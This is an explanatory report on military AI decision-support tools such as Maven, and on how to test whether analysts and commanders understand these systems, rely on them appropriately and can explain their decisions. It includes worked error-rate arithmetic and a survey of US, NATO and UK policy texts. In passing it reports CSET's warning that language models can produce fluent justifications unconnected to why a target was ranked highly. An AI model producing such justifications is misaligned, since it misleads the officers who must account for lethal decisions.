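# Whether a soldier can understand, rely on and explain an AI decision-support system before it is deployed

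## What an AI decision-support system does for a soldier and what the three conditions mean

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information or recommend options to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to search drone footage, manage supplies, compare plans and, most contentiously, find and rank targets. The person may be an analyst at a screen, a staff officer who plans strikes or the commander who approves them. "Operator" here means any of them. Governments and suppliers stress that a human stays in charge. How much that matters depends on what the human can do with the software's output. The operator needs three abilities: to understand the system, to rely on it to the right degree, and to explain the decisions they make with it.

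### From sensor data to a commander's approval

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. Maven now does far more than label imagery. An invented but ordinary case, in which an army suspects that a missile launcher is standing in a shed, shows where people are involved.

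Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts collect more material than analysts can review. An image-recognition model scans the images and marks anything that resembles the objects its developers trained it to find. It outputs a box on the image, a label ("launcher") and usually a confidence score. That score may not match the chance that the label is right. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while its confidence was 90%, according to an Air Force general's remarks recounted in Military Times.

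The next step is fusion, in which the software places the box on a map beside the armed forces' other information about the same spot, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals, old reports and the database entry that records what the building is. If a radar track and an intercept both fit the image, the object is more likely to be a launcher. Fusion can also hide how old information is and where it came from, because a database entry from years ago and a photograph from this morning may appear side by side on the screen as if they were equally reliable.

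At about this point, an analyst reviews the result and decides whether to propose the shed as a target. Public accounts agree on how this process starts and ends but are vaguer about the middle. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the work describe analysts who organised imagery in Maven and then fed the data to large language models (programs that generate text, such as Anthropic's Claude) for tasks that included identifying potential targets. Military Times describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike.

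Ranking matters a good deal because it can determine whether anyone examines an item. A planner will look at the shed today if it is fourth on the list, but perhaps nobody will if it is four-hundredth. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander ever sees before the commander has decided anything.

Maven then recommends a weapon and assembles a strike package, the set of forces and munitions for the attack. Staff write up the proposal. A source who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven told the BBC that officials frequently used it to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command. Advisers then review the proposal. In British doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. The commander approves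 the strike, rejects it or sends it back.

So people decide whether to nominate the shed, whether the strike is lawful and wise, and whether to go ahead. But software may have produced the label, the rank, the choice of weapon and some of the wording on the page the commander reads. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans retained the final authority over what to attack and when. Palantir says that humans select and approve the targets. Both statements describe who holds authority, but not how much any of these people knew about the recommendation in front of them.

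Authority nevertheless separates decision support from a weapon that selects and engages targets itself. War on the Rocks describes two neighbouring cases. A fire-and-forget missile needs no further guidance after launch, but a human has already chosen its target. Automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only in narrow circumstances and within limits that a human set beforehand. A decision-support system does not release weapons. If everyone at headquarters left, the launcher would stay at the top of the list and no one would strike it. This distinction weakens when staff approve whatever appears on the list, which is why their abilities matter.

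Ukraine uses both kinds of machine. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Ukraine's forces use Maven to combine data from thousands of sensors and pick countermeasures against Russian attack drones. Ukrainian companies also build semi-autonomous strike drones, and every company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of them, Aero Center, said that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

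### Maven in the Iran war and since

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, but Stanley's figure does not show how many of the targets Maven proposed or how many of its proposals officers rejected.

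War on the Rocks divides a day by a thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This is an average over a whole force whose staffs work in parallel, so it doesn't show how long any particular officer had. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the human planning time per strike has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar sells the product and is describing planning, not approval, but a person who spends 14 seconds on a strike is not checking much about it.

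The number of users has grown just as fast. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. At least half of the present users must therefore have started this year, and Mazol linked the growth to the war. In March the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent programme with stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September. Harper, writing eight days before that deadline, mentioned the order but did not report that it had been carried out. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). An operator who doubts what Maven shows may therefore have fewer separate tools to check it against. Other armies are following. TechRadar's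 *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* reports a five-year Polish contract worth about $300 million.

The language models inside Maven have changed during the same months. Palantir makes no AI models itself, as Sankar said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), and installs those of other companies. Most reports from the Iran war mention Claude. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying on 10 September that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said in early October that the military had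 still been using Claude the week before, and that Claude was inside Maven. The department now says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Sankar told CBS that it relies instead on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on some that it can host itself, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

The contract dispute also affects operators, because someone who learned Maven in January may open it in October and find much the same screen with a different model behind it. They can't predict the new model's behavior from the old one's. Michael said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but these opinions don't measure how often the models are right.

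### Three abilities of a particular person

Understanding means that the operator can say what the system does, predict where it will fail and read its output correctly. It does not require knowing the mathematics of neural networks. The analyst with the shed needs to know that the detector matches shapes in images and has no information about who is inside, that cloud or snow will make it less accurate, and that a score of 90% does not guarantee that nine in ten labels are correct. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old and the system has changed since, but they show why knowing the average isn't enough. An analyst who had learned only the 60% figure would have expected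 about twice the accuracy Maven actually had in snow.

An operator must understand the kind of question the software is answering, as well as the software itself. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but no amount of data will remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do, so an operator should have less confidence in the second kind of prediction.

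Appropriate reliance means that the operator follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Reliance is what the operator does, though people often call it trust, which is an attitude that a researcher can ask about in a questionnaire. A lieutenant may distrust a ranking but accept it anyway because there are forty more to review before dawn.

An operator whose trust in a system exactly matches its accuracy can still rely on it wrongly. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them correct, and three operators all know this figure.

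- One accepts everything. She ends up with 80 correct decisions and has caught none of the 20 errors.
- Another reasons that a system with 80% accuracy deserves 80% acceptance, and rejects 20 recommendations at random. On average he throws out 16 good ones and 4 bad ones. He is left with 68 correct decisions, which is worse than accepting everything.
- The third checks the recommendations against other evidence, rejects 20 and hits 15 of the bad ones. Five of her rejections were mistakes, and five errors got through, so she has 90 correct decisions.

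All three would give the same answer on a trust questionnaire. What sets the third apart is that she can tell the cases from one another, and only her record against the truth reveals it. (The arithmetic counts every mistake alike. In targeting, a strike on the wrong building and a missed launcher are plainly not alike, so the operator with the most correct decisions need not be the safest one.)

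Explaining a decision means that the operator can give a true, checkable account of why they made it and what part the system played. Suppliers and researchers also call software "explainable" when it displays, for example, the pixels that influenced a label or the reports behind a ranking. Such displays may help, but an officer who clicked "approve" without opening them cannot explain the decision. An analyst using a detector whose inner workings nobody can see can still give a truthful account, each part of which an investigator can check: "The software marked the shed. I compared it with yesterday's image, found fresh tracks, and a second source put a launcher there."

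Language models make it easier to mistake a justification for an explanation, because they produce text that looks like an explanation. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. Claude or its successor could draft a legal justification for a highly ranked target that is fluent and legally correct but has no connection with why the target was ranked highly. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept erroneous recommendations. If the operator repeats the drafted justification to a superior, the superior hears a reason that may have played no part in the decision.

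This condition serves two practical needs. The first is accountability. Karen Gibson, a retired lieutenant general who was Central Command's director of intelligence, told a panel in March that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". The second is learning from errors, which armed forces do by reconstructing them. After the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could work out what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, according to War on the Rocks. They could not do the same if no one could trace how a target reached the list.

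Whether the three conditions are met depends on the person, the system and the task, so a manufacturer cannot deliver them with the software. If any of these changes, the earlier result is no longer enough. For example, a new analyst might take over the desk, engineers might replace the language model, the unit might move from desert to forest, or a planner who used Maven for supply convoys might start using it for targets. Consistent with this, CSET recommends that those involved in lethal operations take exams for qualifications that fit their role, and that units renew their certification regularly. The role matters because the analyst and the commander have different tasks. An analyst might know the image detector's weaknesses thoroughly and know nothing about the ranking, while the commander needs to know which lines of the brief a person has checked.

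An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. One who can list every weakness of a system may still approve its recommendations without checking them when tired. Another who doesn't understand the system can still do well with it for weeks if the cases happen to be easy. And some people give persuasive explanations for decisions they never really made.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

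A soldier can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is following automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied computer aids in aviation in the 1990s, identified two forms of it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice although better evidence is within reach. For example, the software labels the shed a launcher site and the operator approves, although yesterday's photograph, one click away, shows a tractor. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the system raised no alarm. For example, the software displays no warning about the building next door, so the operator assumes there is no problem. After the strike on a school in Minab, officials told Bloomberg that some staff had similarly counted on Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to the Hindustan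 Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir disputes this account.

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong recommendations, in training as well as in war, because a warning that never appeared leaves no record to compare with the facts.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that deserves to be followed. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in a 2015 paper. They found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, including errors, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Similarly, a section of soldiers could see Maven mark a bus as a launcher in the first week and ignore it for the rest of the deployment, including on clear days when it would have found things they missed.

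Both terms describe behaviour relative to the quality of the advice, so nobody can apply them without knowing how good the advice is. An analyst who accepts 95% of recommendations shows no bias if those are the 95% that are correct. An analyst who ignores a detector in fog, where it is correct less than a third of the time, is relying on it correctly rather than showing aversion to algorithms.

### Where the conditions come from

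Much of this vocabulary goes back to the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Research teams built systems that produced an explanation with each output, then tested them on people. The explanations were expected to improve users' mental models, meaning their picture of how the system behaves. A better mental model would lead to better-placed trust, and the two together would improve performance on the task.

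Understanding and appropriate reliance come more or less directly from that sequence, with "trust" redefined from a feeling to something an observer can count. The sequence proved only partly correct. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme manager David Gunning and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help.

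The third condition is less closely related to DARPA's work, in which the software provided explanations to its user. An officer who has to answer to a commander, a lawyer or a board of inquiry must explain both the software's output and their own judgement to people who were not at the screen.

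## What must be settled before the tests begin

Readiness depends on the person, the system and the task, so evaluators must define all three before testing begins. They first specify the decision the system will support, then the users and what each must be able to do, and then the operating conditions. Next they obtain the system's error record under those conditions, and finally they set the pass marks. They follow this order because each step needs something from the one before.

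### The decision, not "the AI"

Nobody can test whether a soldier understands "AI" in general. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that the word covers too many things to judge together. Military AI includes intelligence processing, target nomination, swarm control, logistics and office paperwork, and a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. A product name such as "Maven" is hardly more specific, because a single product can contain several kinds of AI. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the paper's examples, combines vision models that track vehicles, language software that reads messages, alerts that follow rules the user has set, and a box for typing questions. An analyst who wrote the alert rules might know exactly when the alerts will go off but not when the vision models will fail.

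They conclude that people should discuss particular systems. Tests should also specify the context of use, which they set aside for reasons of length, although they think it usually matters more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible. A careless operator may be acceptable when a model counts trucks for a traffic survey, but not when the same model nominates trucks for attack.

Dividing a system too finely for testing can leave faults between the parts unnoticed. For example, the detector and the map can each pass their tests while the analyst still matches a new photograph with an outdated database entry. Defining the test by the decision, and including all the software that feeds into it, avoids this problem.

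For the launcher in the shed, the decision might be whether to send the building to the legal adviser as a suspected launcher site. Evaluators should also write down what else the analyst can do (reject it, ask for another image), how long she has, what evidence she can see apart from the system's output, and how she would decide without the system. The last item is the baseline, and without it a team could pass the test while doing worse with the system than it did with its old tools.

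*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for setting the scope. A commander considering a system should find out whether its uses have clear limits, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the operator and the machine can do as a team. A tool that works out from an image what a sniper at a given point could see has clear limits. Some early products built on language models lack such limits, and their suppliers demonstrated something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, look up facts about countries, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. Probasco and her co-authors expect operators to use such a system for tasks nobody has tested. A statement of the decision should therefore list the uses it excludes.

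### Users and operating conditions

Several people consider the shed in turn, and each needs a separate entry. The analyst must notice when the label is wrong. The legal adviser must know which facts about the building came from software and whether anyone has confirmed them. The commander must know when to send a proposal back.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives operational testers a list to start from. Under the manual, they evaluate how well a user can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it is operating outside the conditions it can handle. They also evaluate whether the user can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether the instructions are good enough.

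Evaluators still have to turn each item into something they can score. For example, they could replace "understands the detector's limitations" with "given ten images, picks out the ones on which the detector will probably fail". Operators should help write these entries, since they know which mistakes are easy to make at the desk. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has similarly recommended that policies for weapons testing in general require continuing input from end users.

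Operating conditions are the places, targets, data, tempo and equipment with which the system and its users have been shown to perform well. A model that works well in one place may fail in another. Probasco and her co-authors point out that software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston won't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. Software that judges public mood from one dialect of Arabic is similarly unsafe to use across the Middle East. In war, the enemy also changes the conditions deliberately, with decoys and camouflage.

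The entry should give more detail than "desert" or "Europe". It should list the season, the sensors, the types of target, the version of each model, the number of recommendations an hour and the limits beyond which the unit stops using the output. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, much as they already do for weapons through rules of engagement.

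### The system's own errors

An error record is a set of cases from the stated conditions, each with the system's output and the correct answer. A single percentage from the supplier cannot replace it.

Suppose a detector searches 1,000 buildings in a northern district, where 50 of them hide a launcher. It flags 60 buildings, and 40 of the flags are correct. Someone could describe this performance with any of three figures, all of them true:

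- Accuracy is 97%, because the detector labelled 970 of the 1,000 buildings correctly.
- Precision is 67%, because 40 of its 60 flags were correct.
- Recall is 80%, because it found 40 of the 50 launchers.

The analyst reviews flags, so she needs the 67% figure. If she has heard only "97% accurate", she will accept far too many flags.

Now her unit moves to a southern district, where only 5 buildings in 1,000 hide a launcher. The detector finds launchers and raises false alarms at the same rates as before. For every 1,000 buildings, it therefore flags 4 launchers and about 21 harmless buildings, so its precision drops to 16% although the software hasn't changed.

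Suppose the analyst accepts 60% of the flags in both districts. In the north she accepts 36, and all of them could be correct. In the south she accepts 15, and at least 11 of them are wrong. Her behaviour alone looks the same in both districts, so evaluators cannot judge reliance without the error record, which must show which cases the system got wrong as well as how many.

Establishing the correct answers for a test is laborious. Evaluators can place known objects on a test range or use old images whose contents someone later confirmed. The Department of Defense's manual sensibly requires that the independent test data share no examples with the data the developers used, and that the developers never see the test data. The test data must also include unfamiliar cases and allow for erroneous inputs, since a test on familiar images would make the system's record look better than it should.

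The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not track performance in operations. For example, engineers might raise a detector's recall by making it flag more buildings. The detector would find more launchers, but the analyst would have less time for each flag. CNAS (2025) advises programme offices to work out the measures with testers and operators.

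For some tools, nobody can build an adequate record. Meteorologists have enormous numbers of past cases, while someone who wants to predict uprisings has a few hundred at most. According to a review that Probasco and her co-authors cite, researchers have adequately validated few of the tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics. Evaluators can check whether an operator knows that such a tool is unproven, but not whether the operator relies on it to the right degree, because nobody knows what that degree is.

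Better wording on the screen would help a little. "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future. Probasco and her co-authors prefer a display that reports how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past, so the operator can at least ask how many past cases there were.

### Pass marks before results

With the error record in hand, evaluators can work out what a score would mean in use. The number of wrong recommendations that get past the analysts is:

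recommendations × the system's error rate × (1 − the share of errors the analysts catch)

Suppose a staff reviews 300 recommendations a day, the system is wrong in 10% of them and the analysts catch 90% of its errors. Three wrong recommendations a day then reach the legal adviser. If snow raises the error rate to 40%, the analysts have to catch 97.5% of the errors to keep that number at three. Whether a 90% catch rate is good enough therefore depends on how many errors the system makes. The legal adviser and the commander may stop some of the remaining errors, but only if they check something that the analysts did not.

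A figure of three a day may horrify the commander who has to accept it. But if the unit refuses to set a figure, it will still accept some number in practice, and will only find out later what that number was.

Analysts also need a score for how often they accept good advice, because someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Evaluators also have to decide how many cases the test will contain. Suppose analysts must catch 90% of the seeded errors (wrong recommendations included on purpose) to pass, and the test has 20 of them. An analyst who catches only 75% of errors on average will still catch 18 or more about one time in eleven. With 100 seeded errors, her chance of passing by luck is below one in a thousand. Writing 100 convincing errors is a lot of work, so evaluators will be under pressure to settle for 20.

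Evaluators must do all of this before they see any results, because afterwards it is too easy to explain away a failure. If the analysts fail by catching only 78% of the errors, someone will point out, perhaps correctly, that this is better than last year or that the four weakest analysts had just finished a night shift. The unit should also write down beforehand what will follow a failure, such as more training, a narrower use or no use at all.

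### What official texts require of users

None of the official texts described here gives a numerical pass mark for operators. They require understanding, but they word the requirement differently and are not equally binding.

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability, which concerns users most directly, requires the relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how to operate it. It also requires methods and data sources that others can audit. Reliability requires each system to have explicit, well-defined uses and the department to test it within those uses. The principles do not specify who the relevant personnel are or how much understanding is appropriate.

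The principles appear word for word in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole department. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators in a weapon's capabilities and tactics. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, who must verify before fielding that the training and interface have been shown to allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. This is close to a rule that users must be ready before a weapon is fielded, although the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent military need.

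However, the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that cue targets to an operator or rank targets the operator has selected. It therefore covers ranking software inside a weapon, but appears not to cover a separate planning platform such as Maven, even if the platform performs much the same task.

The directive's requirements for users are also weaker than they look. A service can certify that its operators took a course without knowing whether they would spot a wrong target. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group in Washington, notes that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but these apply to the weapon's autonomy, not to its user.

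The operational-test manual covers more of the relevant software, since it applies to AI-enabled systems generally. It binds the department's testers and programme managers, though the director of operational testing can approve exceptions for the programmes he oversees. The scale of testing depends on the risk. But as the manual stood in April 2025, it did not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models inside Maven, because test procedures for it were not mature. It therefore covered a detector that labels the shed, but not a generative model that drafts the case for striking it.

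The manual's list for testers also doesn't include a count of how often users follow wrong advice or reject good advice. The nearest items are the user's ability to react to unexpected behaviour and "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but a user can be confident and wrong. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, names "calibrated trust" as something to test, but a programme can depart from it because it is only guidance. All these texts predate the department's January 2026 strategy to accelerate its AI projects, issued under the name it now uses, the Department of War (2026).

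NATO's members endorsed six principles of responsible use in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy. One is explainability and traceability, under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. The principles are political commitments that each member has to put into practice. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own five principles in 2022, in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. One of these, "understanding", covers a system's outputs as well as the system itself, so it is closer to what an analyst needs at the screen. Neither set of principles includes a numerical standard. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a set of internal directions that British defence organisations have to follow but that is not an Act of Parliament.

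The broadest text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, and quotes its provision on training. Under this provision, states should train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI until they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision covers commanders as well as analysts, and decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding.

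An evaluator can therefore take the list of abilities from these texts, but has to supply the scores.

### A supply planner and a targeting tool

The scores should depend on what happens when the decision is wrong. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) observe that the level and kind of trust an AI system requires differ with its purpose. Broad categories of use are not specific enough to set the scores, because Probasco and her co-authors' table of military uses lists both resupply planning and artillery target selection under "planning and execution".

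If a supply tool recommends 40,000 litres of fuel for a unit that needs 50,000, the unit complains within a day or two and the planner sends another truck. Each delivery also adds a case to the tool's error record with almost no extra effort. A mistaken strike recommended by a targeting tool can't be undone, and it may not enter the record, because afterwards nobody may be able to tell what was in the building that was hit. Users of the targeting tool need much more testing before deployment, because its errors are graver and the feedback on them is poorer.

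No official text prescribes the following requirements, but they follow from that difference.

| | Supply-planning tool | Targeting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users to test | The planner | The analyst, the legal adviser and the commander |
| Error record | Past deliveries in similar terrain and seasons; each new delivery adds to it | Independent cases with known contents for each target type, region and season, including decoys and outdated database entries |
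| Understanding | The planner can tell which stock figures are old and when forecasts of demand fail | Each user can pick out likely failures in the output that he or she reviews |
| Reliance | A limit on total shortages and waste, with spot checks | Separate marks for catching wrong targets and for accepting correct ones |
| Explanation | A log of the forecast and the planner's changes | For each target, an account that an investigator can check against the evidence |
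| New test | When forecasts start to drift | Before further use, whenever the model, region or target type changes |

Some supply decisions belong in the right-hand column. If a tool chooses a convoy's route through a mined area, a mistake can kill the drivers, and sending another truck cannot undo that.

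## Testing whether the operator understands the system

To test understanding, evaluators assess the operator's mental model, the working picture of the system that DARPA's programme hoped to improve with explanations. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still know that her old car stalls on cold mornings, and so leave home early. An operator needs the same kind of practical understanding. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) count the user's task, goals and current situation as part of the mental model, along with the software. They add that people's mental models are rarely complete or coherent. Evaluators can't inspect a mental model directly, so they have to infer it from what the operator says and does.

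### What the operator needs to know

For the analyst who reviews the suspected launcher in the shed, a good enough mental model would cover five things:

- what the detector is for, and what it can't tell her, such as whether a launcher works
- what goes into the result and how old it is, such as a photograph from this morning and a database entry from seven years ago
- which mistakes the detector usually makes, such as flagging fuel trucks and missing launchers under nets
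- what the confidence score means, and where engineers checked it
- what failure looks like from her desk, such as a sudden jump in the number of flags, or a score that swings widely between two photographs of the same shed

The operator can leave the design of the neural network, the training procedure and the servers to engineers. A useful test for what she needs to know is whether it would change what she does when the system flags something. For example, she doesn't need to know how many training images there were, but she does need to know that none showed winter conditions. A general course on AI may not mention that gap, and experiments with military personnel suggest that a little general knowledge of AI can increase over-reliance.

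Daniel Eichler, a pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, make a similar distinction in War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*. They want an infantryman to know roughly how the software reaches its answer, so that he can recognise a factor it has left out. In their experience, the US government gives users a highly technical manual and spends little time teaching them how the software works. They propose giving units "application translators", officers or sergeants with a background in computer science and statistics, whom operators could consult as pilots consult mechanics.

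Soldiers ask for much the same information. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires that US Army researchers gave to soldiers after exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. The largest had 140 respondents and the smallest 10. The soldiers wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe, how accurate it is, how often it has succeeded and failed on similar missions, what it can do, and at what ranges it is safe and effective. Those who would have to make the decisions also wanted to try the system themselves in bad conditions. If they couldn't, they wanted to hear from soldiers who had and to see test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

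The list doesn't include the age of the data, perhaps because most of the questions concerned weapons that would select targets themselves, and a weapon's sensor detects what is in front of it now. For a planning platform that puts old records beside new photographs, the age of the data should be near the top of the list.

In one of the questionnaires, 22 soldiers said how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its report. Their answers started at 60% and averaged between 70% and 80%. The researchers warn that the sample is small. A more basic difficulty is that a soldier can't sensibly choose a threshold without knowing what the percentage measures.

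### Reading "90%"

Eichler and Thompson imagine a small drone that reports three men a kilometre ahead, "59 percent" likely to be hostile. One soldier will treat this as a coin toss, while another will treat the men as hostile because the figure is more than half. Eichler and Thompson would like both soldiers to think of 100 such groups, 59 of them hostile. This reading is much better, but it is correct only if someone has compared the scores with what groups in similar places turned out to be.

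Percentages in a supplier's brochure are just as easy to misread. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, and 2% of the objects in the area are targets. Out of 10,000 objects:

- 200 are targets, and the detector flags 180 of them
- 9,800 are something else, and the detector flags 490 of them

That makes 670 flags, of which 180 are real. In general terms, the chance that a flag is real is

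(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

An operator who hears "90%" and mistakes recall (the share of targets found) for precision (the share of flags that are real) would expect about 603 of the 670 flags to be real. Asking her, "Of the next 100 flags in this area, about how many will be real?" would expose the mistake, because she would answer 90 when the correct answer is 27. She would also see a second look at the evidence as a formality, although it is most of the job when only about one flag in four is real.

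An operator could pass by memorising the 27% figure, so evaluators should ask again about a district with more or fewer targets, where the precision will differ. They could also ask how the chance that an object is a target changes if a second sensor flags it too. If the second sensor is a radar with the same error rates as the detector, and its errors are independent of the detector's, the chance rises from 27% to about 87%. If it is another program analysing the same photograph, the same shadow will probably mislead both, and the chance may hardly rise.

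The confidence score beside an individual flag has a similar problem. Engineers call a score calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the objects scored at 90% are targets. Suppose they checked this on a set of images in which half of the objects were targets, and the analyst then uses the detector in an area where one object in fifty is a target. If nothing else has changed, an object scored at 90% now has only about a 16% chance of being a target. At 75%, the middle of the range that the 22 soldiers asked for, the chance is about 6%.

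The analyst doesn't need to do this arithmetic, and often she can't, because nobody knows exactly how many launchers an enemy has hidden in a district. But she does need to know that the score came from a different area and will be too high where there are fewer targets.

### Four tests and what each one misses

Much of the research on testing people's mental models uses game-playing agents, because researchers can stop a game at any point and know exactly what the agent will do next. With some changes, the same methods work for a detector or a ranking tool.

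In a prediction test, evaluators run the system on recorded cases that the analyst has never seen. They show her only the inputs, and she writes down what she thinks the system will output. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that she also state how sure she is and give her reasons. The evaluators then compare her predictions with the system's outputs.

The choice of cases matters most in this test. Suppose the detector labelled 28 of 40 images correctly. An analyst who is good at recognising launchers, and who assumes the detector will label images as she would, will predict those 28 labels without knowing anything about the detector. Only the 12 errors can show whether she understands it. Evaluators should also check beforehand that she can read the display. In the experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants had to correctly identify an agent's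 actions in clips of the strategy game StarCraft II before predicting what it would do next.

Marking predictions only as right or wrong discards information about how close they were. In *Loss in Value*, by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 69 people with no background in AI predicted 17 moves by an agent playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Each participant saw one of two versions of the agent's explanations. The two groups differed visibly on only one move when predictions were marked right or wrong, but on six when they were scored by how far the agent's own rating of the predicted move was from its rating of the move it made. A ranking tool can be tested the same way. An analyst who expected the shed to be fifth on the list when it was fourth understands the ranking better than one who expected it to be three-hundredth.

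An operator may score well on this test for the wrong reasons, so the written reasons are worth reading. A good score also provides little information about cases unlike those in the test.

A sorting test requires less detailed predictions. Before she sees any outputs, the analyst divides the cases into those she expects the system to handle and those she expects it won't. This is closer to her job, since she seldom needs to predict the exact label but often needs to know when to slow down. Suppose again that the detector fails on 12 of 40 images. She puts 9 of those 12 in the "won't handle" pile, and 4 of the 28 that it handled. Evaluators need both figures, since she could catch all 12 failures by putting every image in that pile.

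The sorting test can penalize an operator for sensible judgment. A detector sometimes gets a snowy image right by luck, and an analyst who distrusted it then loses a mark. Using several cases for each condition reduces this problem. The test can also miss failures that aren't visible in the image, such as those caused by an outdated database entry, so some cases should have warning signs only in the records.

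Pausing a simulation tests whether the operator uses what she knows while she is working. Mica Endsley developed the method for fighter pilots in the 1980s. The operator works through a realistic scenario, and the evaluators freeze it at moments she can't predict and blank the screen. They ask her what the system is doing, why, which data it is using and what would make it wrong. An analyst who correctly explained in the classroom that cloud degrades the detector may still fail to notice during the scenario that the last ten images were cloudy.

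Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar but slower method. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course, and stopped a simple tank game 14 times. Each time, the participants clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and explained why. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

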